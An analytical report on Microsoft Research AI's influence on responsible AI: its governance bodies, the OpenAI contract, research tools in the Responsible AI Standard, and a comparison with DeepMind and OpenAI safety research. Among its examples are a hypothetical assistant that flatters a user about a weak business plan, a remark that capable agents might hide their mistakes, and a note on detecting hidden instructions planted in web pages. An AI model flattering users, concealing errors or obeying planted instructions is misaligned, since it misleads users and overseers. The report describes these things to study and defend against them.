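# Microsoft Research AI's influence on responsible and safe AI: an assessment

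## Microsoft Research AI, the bodies around it and the OpenAI contract

Microsoft Research AI (MSR AI) was an organisation that Microsoft set up within Microsoft Research in July 2017. It brought together about a hundred AI researchers under Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist. Its people also contributed to what Microsoft calls responsible AI, which covers the principles, internal rules and reviews meant to keep the company's AI systems fair, reliable and accountable. AI safety overlaps with responsible AI and also covers the danger of very capable systems acting against their makers' intentions. It includes alignment research, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend.

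Microsoft's record in either field is hard to credit to one group. The lab did research, a committee called Aether gave advice, an Office of Responsible AI wrote and enforced rules, and since 2024 a separate division called Microsoft AI has built models and consumer products. Microsoft also came to rely on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for its most powerful models, under a contract that for a time restricted what Microsoft could build itself.

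### The lab and what became of it

Harry Shum, a Microsoft executive vice president, announced the lab in London on 12 July 2017. *Microsoft Debuts AI Unit to Take on Tricky Questions* (Darrow, 2017) reported that it had about 100 researchers in Redmond, Washington, and compared it to DeepMind, Google's AI research organisation. Research Live (2017) named Horvitz as its leader. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Creates New AI Lab to Take on Google's DeepMind* (2017) listed DeepMind, Google Brain, the small Czech company GoodAI and OpenAI as rivals. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI two years later.

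The lab's scientific aim was more general artificial intelligence, meaning a single system that could handle many kinds of problem. Bloomberg gave the example of a program that could plan a drive across a city, work out how to reduce a tax bill and understand sarcasm. Horvitz thought the field had fragmented, with computer vision specialists rarely talking to language specialists, and he wanted them to work on common goals again. The lab also planned to hire cognitive psychologists and to work with the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

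In its announcement, Microsoft called the lab "a research and incubation hub" and also gave it the commercial job of getting new AI techniques into products faster. The following week Horvitz (2017), in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*, added the aim of "augmenting human cognition".

Safety was not one of the lab's stated aims. Microsoft did write that people should be able to understand how AI tools work and that the tools should be as unbiased as possible, but also that it had no wish to "put the brakes on this speed of progress". Horvitz ended his summit talk by discussing responsibility and urged computer scientists to work with lawyers, psychologists and ethicists. But the standing body for such questions was Aether, which Microsoft made public on the same day as the lab. It is unfair to fault MSR AI for not being a safety lab, since nobody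 gave it that purpose, although its researchers could still do safety work under other headings.

Microsoft does not appear to have announced that MSR AI closed, merged or changed its name, and no public document seems to show when the name fell out of use. In an undated staff profile, Microsoft says that Ece Kamar, who researches how people and AI systems work together, oversees research on human-centred AI and is deputy director of the "Microsoft Research Lab" and technical adviser to Aether. The profile mentions the "new Bing", the chatbot search engine that Microsoft launched in February 2023, which dates it to about 2023. It does not mention MSR AI. A promotional profile can't establish when the lab ended, but this one is consistent with staff staying on after the name was dropped.

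Kamar later took charge of AI Frontiers, a newer lab within Microsoft Research, which makes it the most likely successor to MSR AI. That link is based on her career and her subject, and Microsoft does not seem to have stated that AI Frontiers took over MSR AI's staff or remit. For the years after the launch, it is therefore safer to credit named researchers and projects than "MSR AI" as an institution.

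### Who advises, who rules and who builds

Aether started as a panel with members from every Microsoft division. Its name stood for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", and Microsoft later added the word "effects". Its founding date is uncertain. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, he and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, founded it in 2016, but the page also lists 2017 as its first year. Horvitz and Bloomberg both described it as new in July 2017. Perhaps the founders agreed on the committee in 2016 and Microsoft made it public the next summer, but that is a guess.

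Bloomberg wrote that the panel would provide "ethical oversight" and report directly to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Horvitz wrote only that it would advise Nadella and the other senior leaders, and his wording is closer to what Aether does now. In its early years it had a stronger hand, because it ran the Sensitive Uses review. One of its working groups proposed in 2017 that some AI applications should go through a special review before release. A proposed product or service counts as sensitive if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of the following:

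1. seriously injuring someone, physically or psychologically;
2. damaging someone's legal position or life opportunities, for instance their immigration status, their rights in a criminal case, or their access to credit, education, work, housing or healthcare;
3. restricting or undermining someone's human rights, among them privacy, free expression, free movement and freedom from discrimination.

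Reviewers from several disciplines then study the case, compare it with earlier decisions and write guidance for the product team. While Aether ran the process, hard or novel cases went to the full committee. Aether took unresolved questions to Microsoft's senior leaders, often with several options and their trade-offs. The reviews led Microsoft to turn down some customer engagements and limit others, according to *Aether Committee*, Horvitz's description of his own committee on his site. It doesn't name the customers or give a count, so outsiders can't tell how often the reviews changed anything.

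All three criteria concern harm to individual people from a particular application, such as a tool that screens loan applicants. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose model with thousands of possible uses, and Microsoft has examined such models by other routes. Aether runs what it calls Laser studies, in which experts from across the company spend weeks or months on one emerging technology. Laser studies of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, gave the product teams guidance months before general release. Another route is the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft shares with OpenAI.

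In 2019 Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the Sensitive Uses review. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, leads the Office. The Office worked with Aether's experts to write the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI systems. It also handles Microsoft's external AI policy work. Product teams must follow the Standard, so the Office has binding power over them that Aether lacks. Aether has since gone back to advising, mostly on new and unsettled questions.

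Microsoft AI is a separate division from Microsoft Research. It runs the company's consumer AI business, which includes the Copilot assistant, and decides which models to train and what goes into its products. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead it. The division is also distinct from Microsoft AI and Research, a group of about 7,500 people that Microsoft assembled from its labs and product teams in September 2016.

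The founding announcements gave MSR AI no say in whether a product shipped. Any influence it had on those decisions came through people who held two roles. Horvitz led the lab while chairing Aether, and Kamar later advised Aether while holding a research post. This overlap is probably why outsiders confuse the bodies with one another.

### The contract with OpenAI

Much of what the public knows about the contract came out in 2025 and 2026, through press leaks, company announcements and the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The investment figures below come from Quartz's trial coverage (2026), and the information on the GPT-3 licence comes from GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) is the source for the January 2025 change.

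- 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion. OpenAI makes it the preferred partner for commercialising technology that falls short of artificial general intelligence (AGI).
- 2020: Microsoft takes an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year.
- 2021: Microsoft invests $2 billion.
- 2023: Microsoft invests $10 billion, and the two companies add a second, profit-based test of AGI.
- March 2024 at the latest: the contract bars Microsoft from its own AGI research and caps the size of the models it may train.
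- January 2025: Microsoft gives up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.
- 28 October 2025: a new agreement frees Microsoft to pursue AGI, with a limit on computing power for models that draw on OpenAI's technology.
- 27 April 2026: an amendment makes Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and cuts the link between OpenAI's payments and its technical progress.

Accounts of the partnership often confuse three separate contract terms. The oldest, from 2019, let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board determined that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to prevent a single profit-driven company from controlling a world-changing technology. The definition of AGI came out at the trial, and techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the 36-page contract describes it as "a highly autonomous system that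 outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

The profit-based test came with the 2023 investment. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, citing the technology news site The Information, reports that this "Sufficient AGI" provision would end Microsoft's exclusive rights once OpenAI's board judged its AI capable of earning the maximum profits owed to investors. Microsoft's maximum was then $92 billion. The AI only had to be capable of earning the money, and Microsoft had to approve the method of judging this. The same figure came up at the trial, in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board in which Smith projected it as the return on $13 billion invested.

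Unlike those two terms, which covered Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's work, the bar restricted Microsoft's own work, and reporters disagree about how far it went. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Microsoft was barred from developing its own AGI until 2030. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) adds the cap on model size, which the contract set as a threshold of computing power, but does not give the number. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes a narrower ban, covering only AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's research.

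The broader reading has better support. When it announced the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", which suggests that it was not free to do so before. Even under the broader reading, Microsoft could still build smaller systems. It kept developing image and voice models and small language models, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, and The Decoder mentions its Phi family of cheaper models.

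The October 2025 agreement lifted the bar but kept part of the cap, although it is often said to have lifted both. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay under compute thresholds. Microsoft described these thresholds as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day, so they probably did not limit it immediately. The agreement also provided that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run to 2032.

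Suleyman used the new freedom within days, announcing a team on 6 November 2025 to build "humanist superintelligence", his term for AI beyond human level that stays in the service of people. He told Axios that frontier models from the team were "a good year or two" away. They seem to have come sooner, since *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) discussed them the following June.

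By then the contract had changed again. As late as February 2026 the companies had said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but in April Microsoft announced that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and it is hard to read it otherwise. Microsoft did not mention the compute thresholds in the announcement, so it is unclear whether they still apply.

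### When the bar took effect

If the bar dates from 2019, it covered most of the years when MSR AI and its successors were active, and it could help explain why Microsoft did little research on AGI and its dangers. If it dates from 2023, it can't explain why Microsoft did little of this research before then.

The Decoder, Axios, and Goldman and Kahn don't say when the bar began. Neither does Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025), which describes it only as "part of its partnership with OpenAI". The firmest evidence of timing comes from Goldman and Kahn, who write that the limits were already in place when Suleyman arrived in March 2024. The original contract is now a public court exhibit and should show whether the bar was there from the start, but coverage of it has focused on the definition of AGI.

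Some circumstantial evidence suggests a later date but does not establish it. The companies reworked their AGI terms in 2023, a natural time to add a bar. The bar's reported end date, 2030, is also the year The Decoder gives for the contract's expiry, so whichever agreement set that expiry may also have introduced the bar.

On present evidence, the bar was in force for the nineteen months from March 2024 to October 2025, and it may have been in force at any time from 2019. It cannot explain anything MSR AI did in its first two years, when its stated aim was more general AI.

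The partnership also held back Microsoft's own researchers independently of any contract clause. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and that investing in OpenAI meant diverting scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He called the decision a "one-way door". He had recognized the risk in an April 2022 email, written as Microsoft prepared the $10 billion investment, in which he said he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

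## How the lab's research entered Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and products

Microsoft's rules for AI recommend tools that its researchers built and include some requirements that grew out of their findings. The easiest example to trace from start to finish is the set of 18 guidelines in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld et al., 2019), written for designers of software whose AI features make mistakes and change as they learn. Horvitz was one of the paper's thirteen authors, and eight of the guidelines match principles he had published in 1999. Because the paper lists most authors' affiliation only as "Microsoft", it can be credited to MSR AI's leader and his colleagues, but not to the lab as a unit.

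### From 168 recommendations to 18 guidelines

The team gathered 168 candidate guidelines from industry guidance, public articles and scholarly papers. Three members sorted these into 35 concepts. They then dropped any that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too tied to one kind of AI, or not really about AI, which left 20. Eleven team members each spent an hour looking for examples of the 20 in products of their choice, 13 products in all. After that they merged the overlaps, split the compound guidelines and removed those they could not see at work in an interface. Eighteen remained, among them:

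- Guideline 2: "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do."
- Guideline 10: "Scope services when in doubt."
- Guideline 11: "Make clear why the system did what it did."

Under Guideline 10, a system should ask or do less when it is unclear what the user wants. For example, a phone keyboard can offer three or four words instead of automatically replacing the user's word.

The team then recruited 49 people with experience in interface design or research, mostly through Microsoft's internal mailing lists. Each examined one AI feature in one of 20 popular products, such as route planning in a navigation app, and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. Two of the products were Microsoft's. After removing duplicates and misreadings, the team had 785 responses: 313 cases of a guideline being followed, 277 violations, 89 neutral ratings and 106 judgments that a guideline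 did not apply. Guideline 11, on explanations, was among the most often violated. Participants found the guidelines on social norms and social biases the least clear. The team reworded nine guidelines after the study, and a panel of 11 experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

This is good evidence that the guidelines are relevant and that designers can understand them, but the study did not measure whether following them prevents harm. Because the team focused on visible features, it left out Horvitz's older principle that a system should weigh costs, benefits and uncertainty before it acts, which developers have to build into the model. That principle is arguably more important for safety than the visible features are. Amershi and colleagues acknowledged such limits, writing that a system could follow the guidelines on norms and biases and still seriously affect people's lives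 or livelihoods.

### Where the research appears in the Standard

Microsoft published version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). It divides the company's six AI principles into 17 goals: five for accountability, three each for transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety, two for privacy and security, and one for inclusiveness. Most goals have numbered requirements that product teams must meet, and many also come with recommended tools and practices for meeting them.

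The Standard mentions the Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction three times, each time as a recommendation. A5.3.1, under the goal on human oversight and control, and T1.2.1, under the goal on making systems intelligible to decision-makers, advise teams to follow the Guidelines when designing the system. RS2.2.1, under the goal on failures and remediations, repeats the advice and adds that following them will "help manage failures".

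Five other research tools appear in the Standard. Amershi, Kamar and colleagues describe the origins of Fairlearn and InterpretML in an overview of Microsoft's research on responsible AI. In a December 2022 guide to the research behind the Standard, Microsoft traces Error Analysis to a 2018 paper by Besmira Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz. The Standard lists no author for CheckList, but a 2020 testing method by Marco Tulio Ribeiro of Microsoft Research and academic colleagues has the same name.

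| Tool | What it does | Who made it | Goals where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Measures how a system's performance differs between groups of people and helps to reduce the gaps | Microsoft researchers with the Azure machine-learning group | F1 (quality of service), F2 (allocation of resources and opportunities) |
| InterpretML | Shows which inputs drove a model's predictions | Microsoft researchers | T1 (intelligibility), F1, F2 |
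| Error Analysis | Finds the kinds of case in which a model fails unusually often | Microsoft, building on the paper by Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz | F1, F2 |
| Datasheets | Record a dataset's origin, contents and limitations | Timnit Gebru and six co-authors, including Microsoft's Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach | F1, F2 |
| CheckList | Tests language software with many small, targeted cases | Probably Ribeiro and academic colleagues | F3 (stereotyping and demeaning outputs) |

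These tools and the Guidelines account for 19 recommendations. Fifteen are under fairness, two under transparency, one under accountability, and one under reliability and safety. Thirteen apply only "if appropriate for the system". A team could therefore comply with the Standard without using any of the six.

The Guidelines are the only research product named in the three reliability and safety goals. The goals' other recommendations are to interview safety experts and customers, and to carry out Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a long-established engineering method for working out how a system could fail and what would follow. The goals cover acceptable error rates, predictable failures, plans for withdrawing a faulty release and monitoring after launch, but not alignment.

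Some of the research shaped the Standard's requirements, so counting tools understates its influence. The best example is T1, the goal on intelligibility, which requires teams to test whether people can interpret a system's output. Microsoft attributes this requirement to two studies, one led by Harmanpreet Kaur and one by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, which showed that designers' intuitions about what data scientists and ordinary users will understand can be wrong. Many items from a fairness checklist that Michael Madaio, Wallach and others designed with practitioners also became requirements. According to the same guide, the Guidelines paper had a broader effect by showing that transparency and reliability could be built into an interface as well as into documentation, and that teams need to plan for failure.

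Wallach and Wortman Vaughan co-wrote all three studies behind these requirements, without Horvitz or Kamar. So the research with the strongest evidence of having changed a binding rule came from Microsoft researchers working on fairness and intelligibility, and nothing in the guide connects it to MSR AI. Work from outside Microsoft also influenced the Standard. A 2020 German report on AI ethics partly influenced its structure of principles, goals, requirements and tools, and its method of identifying who a system affects draws on Value Sensitive Design, an academic approach to building human values into technology.

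All of these attributions are Microsoft's own. The company wrote the guide six months after publishing the Standard. Research scientists were among the more than 30 people who drafted the Standard, so some of them may have been crediting their own papers. Still, the guide specifies which paper influenced which goal, so it is more useful than a general statement that research informed policy.

### An experiment on overreliance

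The Standard also addresses overreliance, or automation bias, people's tendency to accept an AI system's output even when it is wrong. A popular remedy is to have the system explain its output so people can spot bad reasoning. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether this works in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Three of the paper's eight authors, including Kamar, were at Microsoft Research, and the other five at the University of Washington.

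Earlier studies had found that explanations helped people make better decisions, but in those studies the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate, which gave each a chance to correct the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each version of each task. On the review tasks, they paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which participants could not earn by copying the AI because it was right 84% of the time.

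On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate. People shown the AI's recommendation and its confidence level reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. When they were also shown an explanation, which highlighted words that had influenced the AI, they reached 88%. That difference was not statistically significant, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

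The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer persuaded people whether or not it was right, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes there, so participants learned to trust it less.

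The researchers also tried presenting arguments for both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

Two of the Standard's requirements address automation bias. A5.2, which applies to every AI system, requires teams to identify the design features and training materials that will help the people overseeing the system stay aware of the bias. T1.2, which applies to systems that inform decisions by or about people, also requires teams to document how the design "discourages automation bias".

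Neither T1.3 nor A5.4 requires a team to measure how often people accept wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues did. The evaluation under T1.3 covers whether people can interpret the output "reasonably well". A5.4 comes closer because it requires a test of human oversight in realistic conditions, and a strict reviewer could insist that the test include wrong answers. But a team could also satisfy the wording by showing that users had seen and understood a warning, and the experiment gives reason to doubt that this awareness is enough.

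InterpretML, which the Standard recommends under T1, includes LIME, the method that generated the AI's explanations in the review tasks. The recommendation can still be sound, because a developer looking for faults in a model needs something different from a user deciding whether to accept its advice. But a team could add explanations to satisfy one part of T1.2 and worsen the automation bias that another part covers.

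No public source connects this experiment to the Standard. Microsoft's guide to the research behind the Standard does not list it, and the experiment and the Standard may simply reflect a concern shared by people who worked near one another.

Microsoft's researchers kept working on overreliance. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022) reviewed about 60 papers on its causes, measurement and remedies. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) set out questions about it for product teams. The version on Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI* page includes, for example, a question about how the damage from overreliance differs between low-stakes and high-stakes tasks, and a warning that the risk rises when users know little about AI or about the subject. The framework is closer to usable engineering guidance than the two requirements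 in the 2022 Standard.

The problem persists with generative AI. Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) covered a Microsoft study of people who use such tools at work. A researcher Undark interviewed thought the study seemed to link generative AI with less effortful thinking, and added that deadlines could explain why workers skip checking AI output. Lev Tankelevitch, a co-author at Microsoft Research, said people may review that output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes. If deadlines contribute, better interface design can solve only part of the problem.

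### Advice before release and labels on media

Research can also reach a product without passing through the Standard, for example through Aether's Laser studies of GitHub Copilot and GPT-4 before their release. According to *Aether Committee*, experts studied what the systems could do, identified behaviour that might cause harm, and recommended immediate mitigations and longer-term research. Aether shares the results of such studies with Microsoft's senior leaders.

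The main strength of this arrangement is its timing, because a product team can act on a warning more easily before launch than after. But Microsoft doesn't appear to have published either report, or a list of the recommendations the teams accepted. Horvitz calls the studies "influential" but gives no example of something that changed. His claim is plausible because the teams received the advice months in advance, but it rests on his word.

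The work on media provenance is much easier to check. In 2019 an Aether project began developing technical methods to certify where a piece of media came from and whether anyone had altered it. Its contributors included Horvitz and his colleagues Rico Malvar, Paul England and Cedric Fournet. The project led to Project Origin, a collaboration between Microsoft, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the *New York Times*, and later to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition's standard, Content Credentials, attaches a verifiable record of origin to a file. Horvitz says the coalition has more than 100 member companies, within a wider network of over 2,000 organisations that includes camera makers and news publishers.

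Microsoft has since applied the C2PA standard in its own products. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes adding C2PA records and watermarks to AI-generated content across "relevant product surfaces". This fits requirement T3.2 of the 2022 Responsible AI Standard, under which teams must label AI-made images, audio and video intended for use outside the system, although T3.2 does not mention C2PA.

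Of the work in this section, media provenance has the strongest record of practical influence, because other organisations adopted it and the standard is open to inspection. Its purpose is narrow, though. A provenance record can show where a picture came from, but not that what it depicts is true, and it doesn't affect how an AI system behaves.

### What product teams did with the guidance

Microsoft has published examples of products that match the Guidelines. *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* points to Word, which offers several corrections when the right one is uncertain, and to Excel, which displays "Is this helpful?" beneath its suggestions. More recently, the *HAX Design Library* has used the introductory text in Copilot for Word and PowerPoint to illustrate Guideline 1, on making clear what a system can do.

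These examples show that the features fit the Guidelines, but not that the Guidelines caused them. The Word and Excel features appeared in the same article that introduced the Guidelines to the public, so their designers may well have arrived at the same ideas independently.

The problems that Microsoft's researchers reported when teams tried to apply the advice are better evidence. In Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story*, teams struggled to choose between several ways of following a guideline and tended to discover problems late in development, when fixes cost more. The researchers responded with a workbook for early planning, developed with more than 40 AI practitioners, as well as a library of design patterns and a tool for rehearsing common failures. These difficulties suggest that real teams were using the Guidelines, since a company inventing a success story would probably have left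 them out. Microsoft does not say how many teams used the Guidelines or which products changed as a result.

Datasheets had a similar history. Researchers affiliated with Aether found that AI practitioners documented their data informally and inconsistently, and revised the template to fit how practitioners worked. Microsoft also summarises interviews and workshops at three technology companies, where practitioners described a conflict between assessing fairness properly and releasing products on time. A team under that pressure can drop the Standard's optional tools.

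One later study suggests that applying the Guidelines can help without solving overreliance. Microsoft's *Advancing transparency* describes a case study of business experts using a visual AI system designed with the help of existing guidelines for human-AI interaction. Visual explanations improved the experts' ability to make recommendations, but they trusted the output highly whether or not they understood AI, similar to what Bansal and colleagues had found.

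Almost all of this evidence comes from Microsoft itself. The company also reports more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures show how much reviewing takes place, but not how many reviews led to a change or whether research tools played any part. An outside audit comparing products before and after their teams adopted the Guidelines would largely answer these questions, but none seems to exist.

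### The reworked Standard of 2026

Microsoft wrote the 2022 Standard on the assumption that a team could list a system's intended uses and test each one. General-purpose models made that harder. Microsoft added separate requirements for generative AI in 2023 and, over the next two years, further guidance on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It then rebuilt the Standard. *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered the new version in early September 2026.

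The new Standard has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. The developer chapter distinguishes between models, platforms for building with them, and finished applications. Each has core requirements that always apply, and further requirements apply in particular scenarios, such as agents, the most capable models and emotionally sensitive conversations. For those conversations, a new policy requires teams to prevent humanlike behaviour by the system and to help users avoid emotional entanglement. The 2022 Standard required only that people know they are dealing with an AI system.

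Researchers had some part in the revision, but it is hard to say how much. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed, and Microsoft lists their fields as including responsible AI research, engineering, policy, security and product development. Research teams also help to maintain the instructions that turn the policy into engineering work. Microsoft does not appear to have published a new guide crediting particular papers, as it did in 2022, or the full text of the new Standard, so it is unclear whether the Guidelines, Fairlearn and the other tools are still in it.

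The tools Microsoft now promotes are mostly for testing and controlling agents. ASSERT turns a written policy for an agent into tests that developers can repeat. RAMPART regularly checks whether a system still meets its safety and security claims when someone tries to manipulate it. TaskTracker, which Microsoft developed with collaborators, detects hidden instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page containing an instruction to ignore the user. Microsoft's overview of the year's work doesn't credit any of the three to a particular lab. The only project it explicitly credits to Microsoft Research is a study of which design choices help people keep control and rely on AI to the right degree, which directly continues the work on overreliance.

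These tools are closer to AI safety in the narrower sense than anything the 2022 Standard recommended. Microsoft has also added loss of control to the risks it tracks under its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate policy for its most capable models. The new Standard's scenario requirements direct teams to the same expectations.

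## How the lab compared with the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has covered loss of control only since February 2026. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were working on a related problem by June 2017, a month before Microsoft launched MSR AI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from the difficulty of writing down what people want. A robot that learns to clean a table by trial and error needs a score to maximise, and a badly chosen score can reward behaviour nobody intended.

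Their solution was to learn the score from people's choices. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network gives each clip a score r, and the researchers adjust the network until its scores predict people's choices through this formula:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The system trains to earn a high predicted score while people keep comparing new clips. With at most five hours of feedback from non-experts, it learned most of a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks. From about an hour of feedback, it also learned to do a backflip, which has no obvious scoring rule.

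Microsoft's researchers mostly studied systems that made predictions for people. In 2017 Kamar, Horvitz and two colleagues published a method for finding cases where a classifier is wrong but highly confident. It groups similar cases, then uses a limited number of checks on the groups where mistakes look most likely. Others at the company studied unfair errors and users who misunderstood what a system could do. This work later contributed to the Responsible AI Standard.

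### The example of a flattering assistant

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a weak business plan is sound, and it says yes because the person hopes to hear that. A researcher in the OpenAI and DeepMind tradition would look for the fault in what the assistant learned to maximise. One remedy is to have people compare honest answers with flattering ones and retrain the assistant on their choices.

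This works only if the people comparing answers prefer honest ones. If they pick the flattering answer 80% of the time, the formula fits best when that answer scores about 1.4 points higher, and a system that maximises the score will flatter every time. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic which found that people, and models trained on their preferences, can favour a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

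Microsoft's researchers would more likely have started with the user. They would have asked whether the assistant shows how sure it is, whether the person checks the answer, and whether novices get worse answers than experts. Bansal and colleagues took this approach in their experiment on overreliance, which showed that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. A better interface might keep this user from making a bad decision, but the assistant would still tend to flatter. If retraining reduced the flattery, researchers would still not know how people respond to the errors that remain.

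### Blind spots

Microsoft's work on agents was its closest to alignment research. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied how an agent trained in a simulator could learn where its training would lead it to make mistakes. Three of the five authors, including Kamar and Horvitz, were at Microsoft Research, and the other two were at MIT.

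Their example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator that had no ambulances. On a real road, the car treats an ambulance like any other vehicle and keeps driving when it should pull over. More practice in the simulator can't fix this, because the car can't tell an ambulance from other vehicles.

The researchers defined a blind spot as a simulator state in which the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent. One report of an unacceptable action is therefore enough to establish a blind spot, but even many reports of acceptable actions don't prove that a state is safe. The researchers used a statistical method to estimate how far to trust the reports, then trained a classifier to predict blind spots in states the agent had not visited. When the classifier flagged a state, the agent asked for help.

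They tested this on altered versions of two simple video games, with a program playing the human helper. In the one based on Flappy Bird, the bird had to fly low near copper pipes but could not see what the pipes were made of. With a lenient helper, who objected only to the worse mistakes, an agent that never asked for help scored -316 and one that always asked scored 13. An agent that had learned from corrections to its own flying scored -125 and asked for help 14% of the time.

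Learning from an expert's demonstrations could leave an agent worse off than having no help. When the expert demonstrated good flying and then reviewed the points where the agent would have acted differently, the agent scored -373. The expert had stayed out of trouble, so the agent learned little about the situations where it would get into trouble.

The corrections closed more than half of the gap between never asking and always asking, which is a good result for so few questions, although -125 is still a bad score. The method also depends on a cooperative agent. The games gave the agent no reason to hide its mistakes, and alignment researchers worry that more capable systems might hide theirs.

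### Side effects

A second line of work dealt with agents that damage something else while doing their job. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses the example of a robot that pushes a box across a room as fast as it can and dirties a rug, because its designers never specified that the rug should stay clean. Kamar was the only author from Microsoft.

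Their method ranks the agent's aims. The agent first works out the best way to do its task, then accepts a fixed amount of extra cost, called slack, to reduce the harm it causes. It learns which actions are harmful from human feedback or by exploring. In a simulated driving test, each step cost 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed brought a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby.

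Corrections again worked well with relatively few examples. Asking about randomly chosen situations also reduced the harm substantially after 500 queries, but demonstrations did not always help, even in larger numbers. Every form of feedback did worse when the agent could not perceive the relevant detail, such as the type of floor. If the rug covers the whole floor, the agent cannot avoid dirtying it, however much it learns. For such cases the researchers proposed having a person change the surroundings, for instance by moving the rug.

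DeepMind worked on the same problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, rewarded an agent for staying able to do other tasks later, on the theory that a harmful side effect usually closes off options. With this approach, the designer does not have to list every harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues objected that methods of this kind are sensitive to how change is measured and need knowledge of how the environment works.

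However, the two groups framed the problem differently. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) argued that a system can cause side effects without having the wrong values. For example, self-driving cars in Boston were right to try to avoid obstacles, but seagulls brought them to a halt because the cars lacked the information that edging forward would scare the birds away.

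They also wrote that harms short of catastrophe deserve equal attention, partly because developers generally test carefully for catastrophic failures before deployment. This argument was reasonable for robots and cars in 2020, but it is much weaker for general-purpose models, whose makers still have trouble specifying which catastrophic failures to test for. The researchers said their method does not suit safety-critical harms, since it prioritizes the task over avoiding damage.

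### Who could stop a release

| | MSR AI and its successors | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main failure studied | Unreliable or unfair predictions, and users who trust them too much | Agents that pursue the wrong objective or cause side effects | Systems that pursue the wrong objective |
| Systems studied at first | Classifiers, decision aids, small simulated agents | Game-playing and simulated agents | Game-playing agents and simulated robots |
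| Typical methods | Error analysis, design guidelines, fairness tools, blind-spot prediction | Learning from preferences, penalties for side effects | Learning from preferences |
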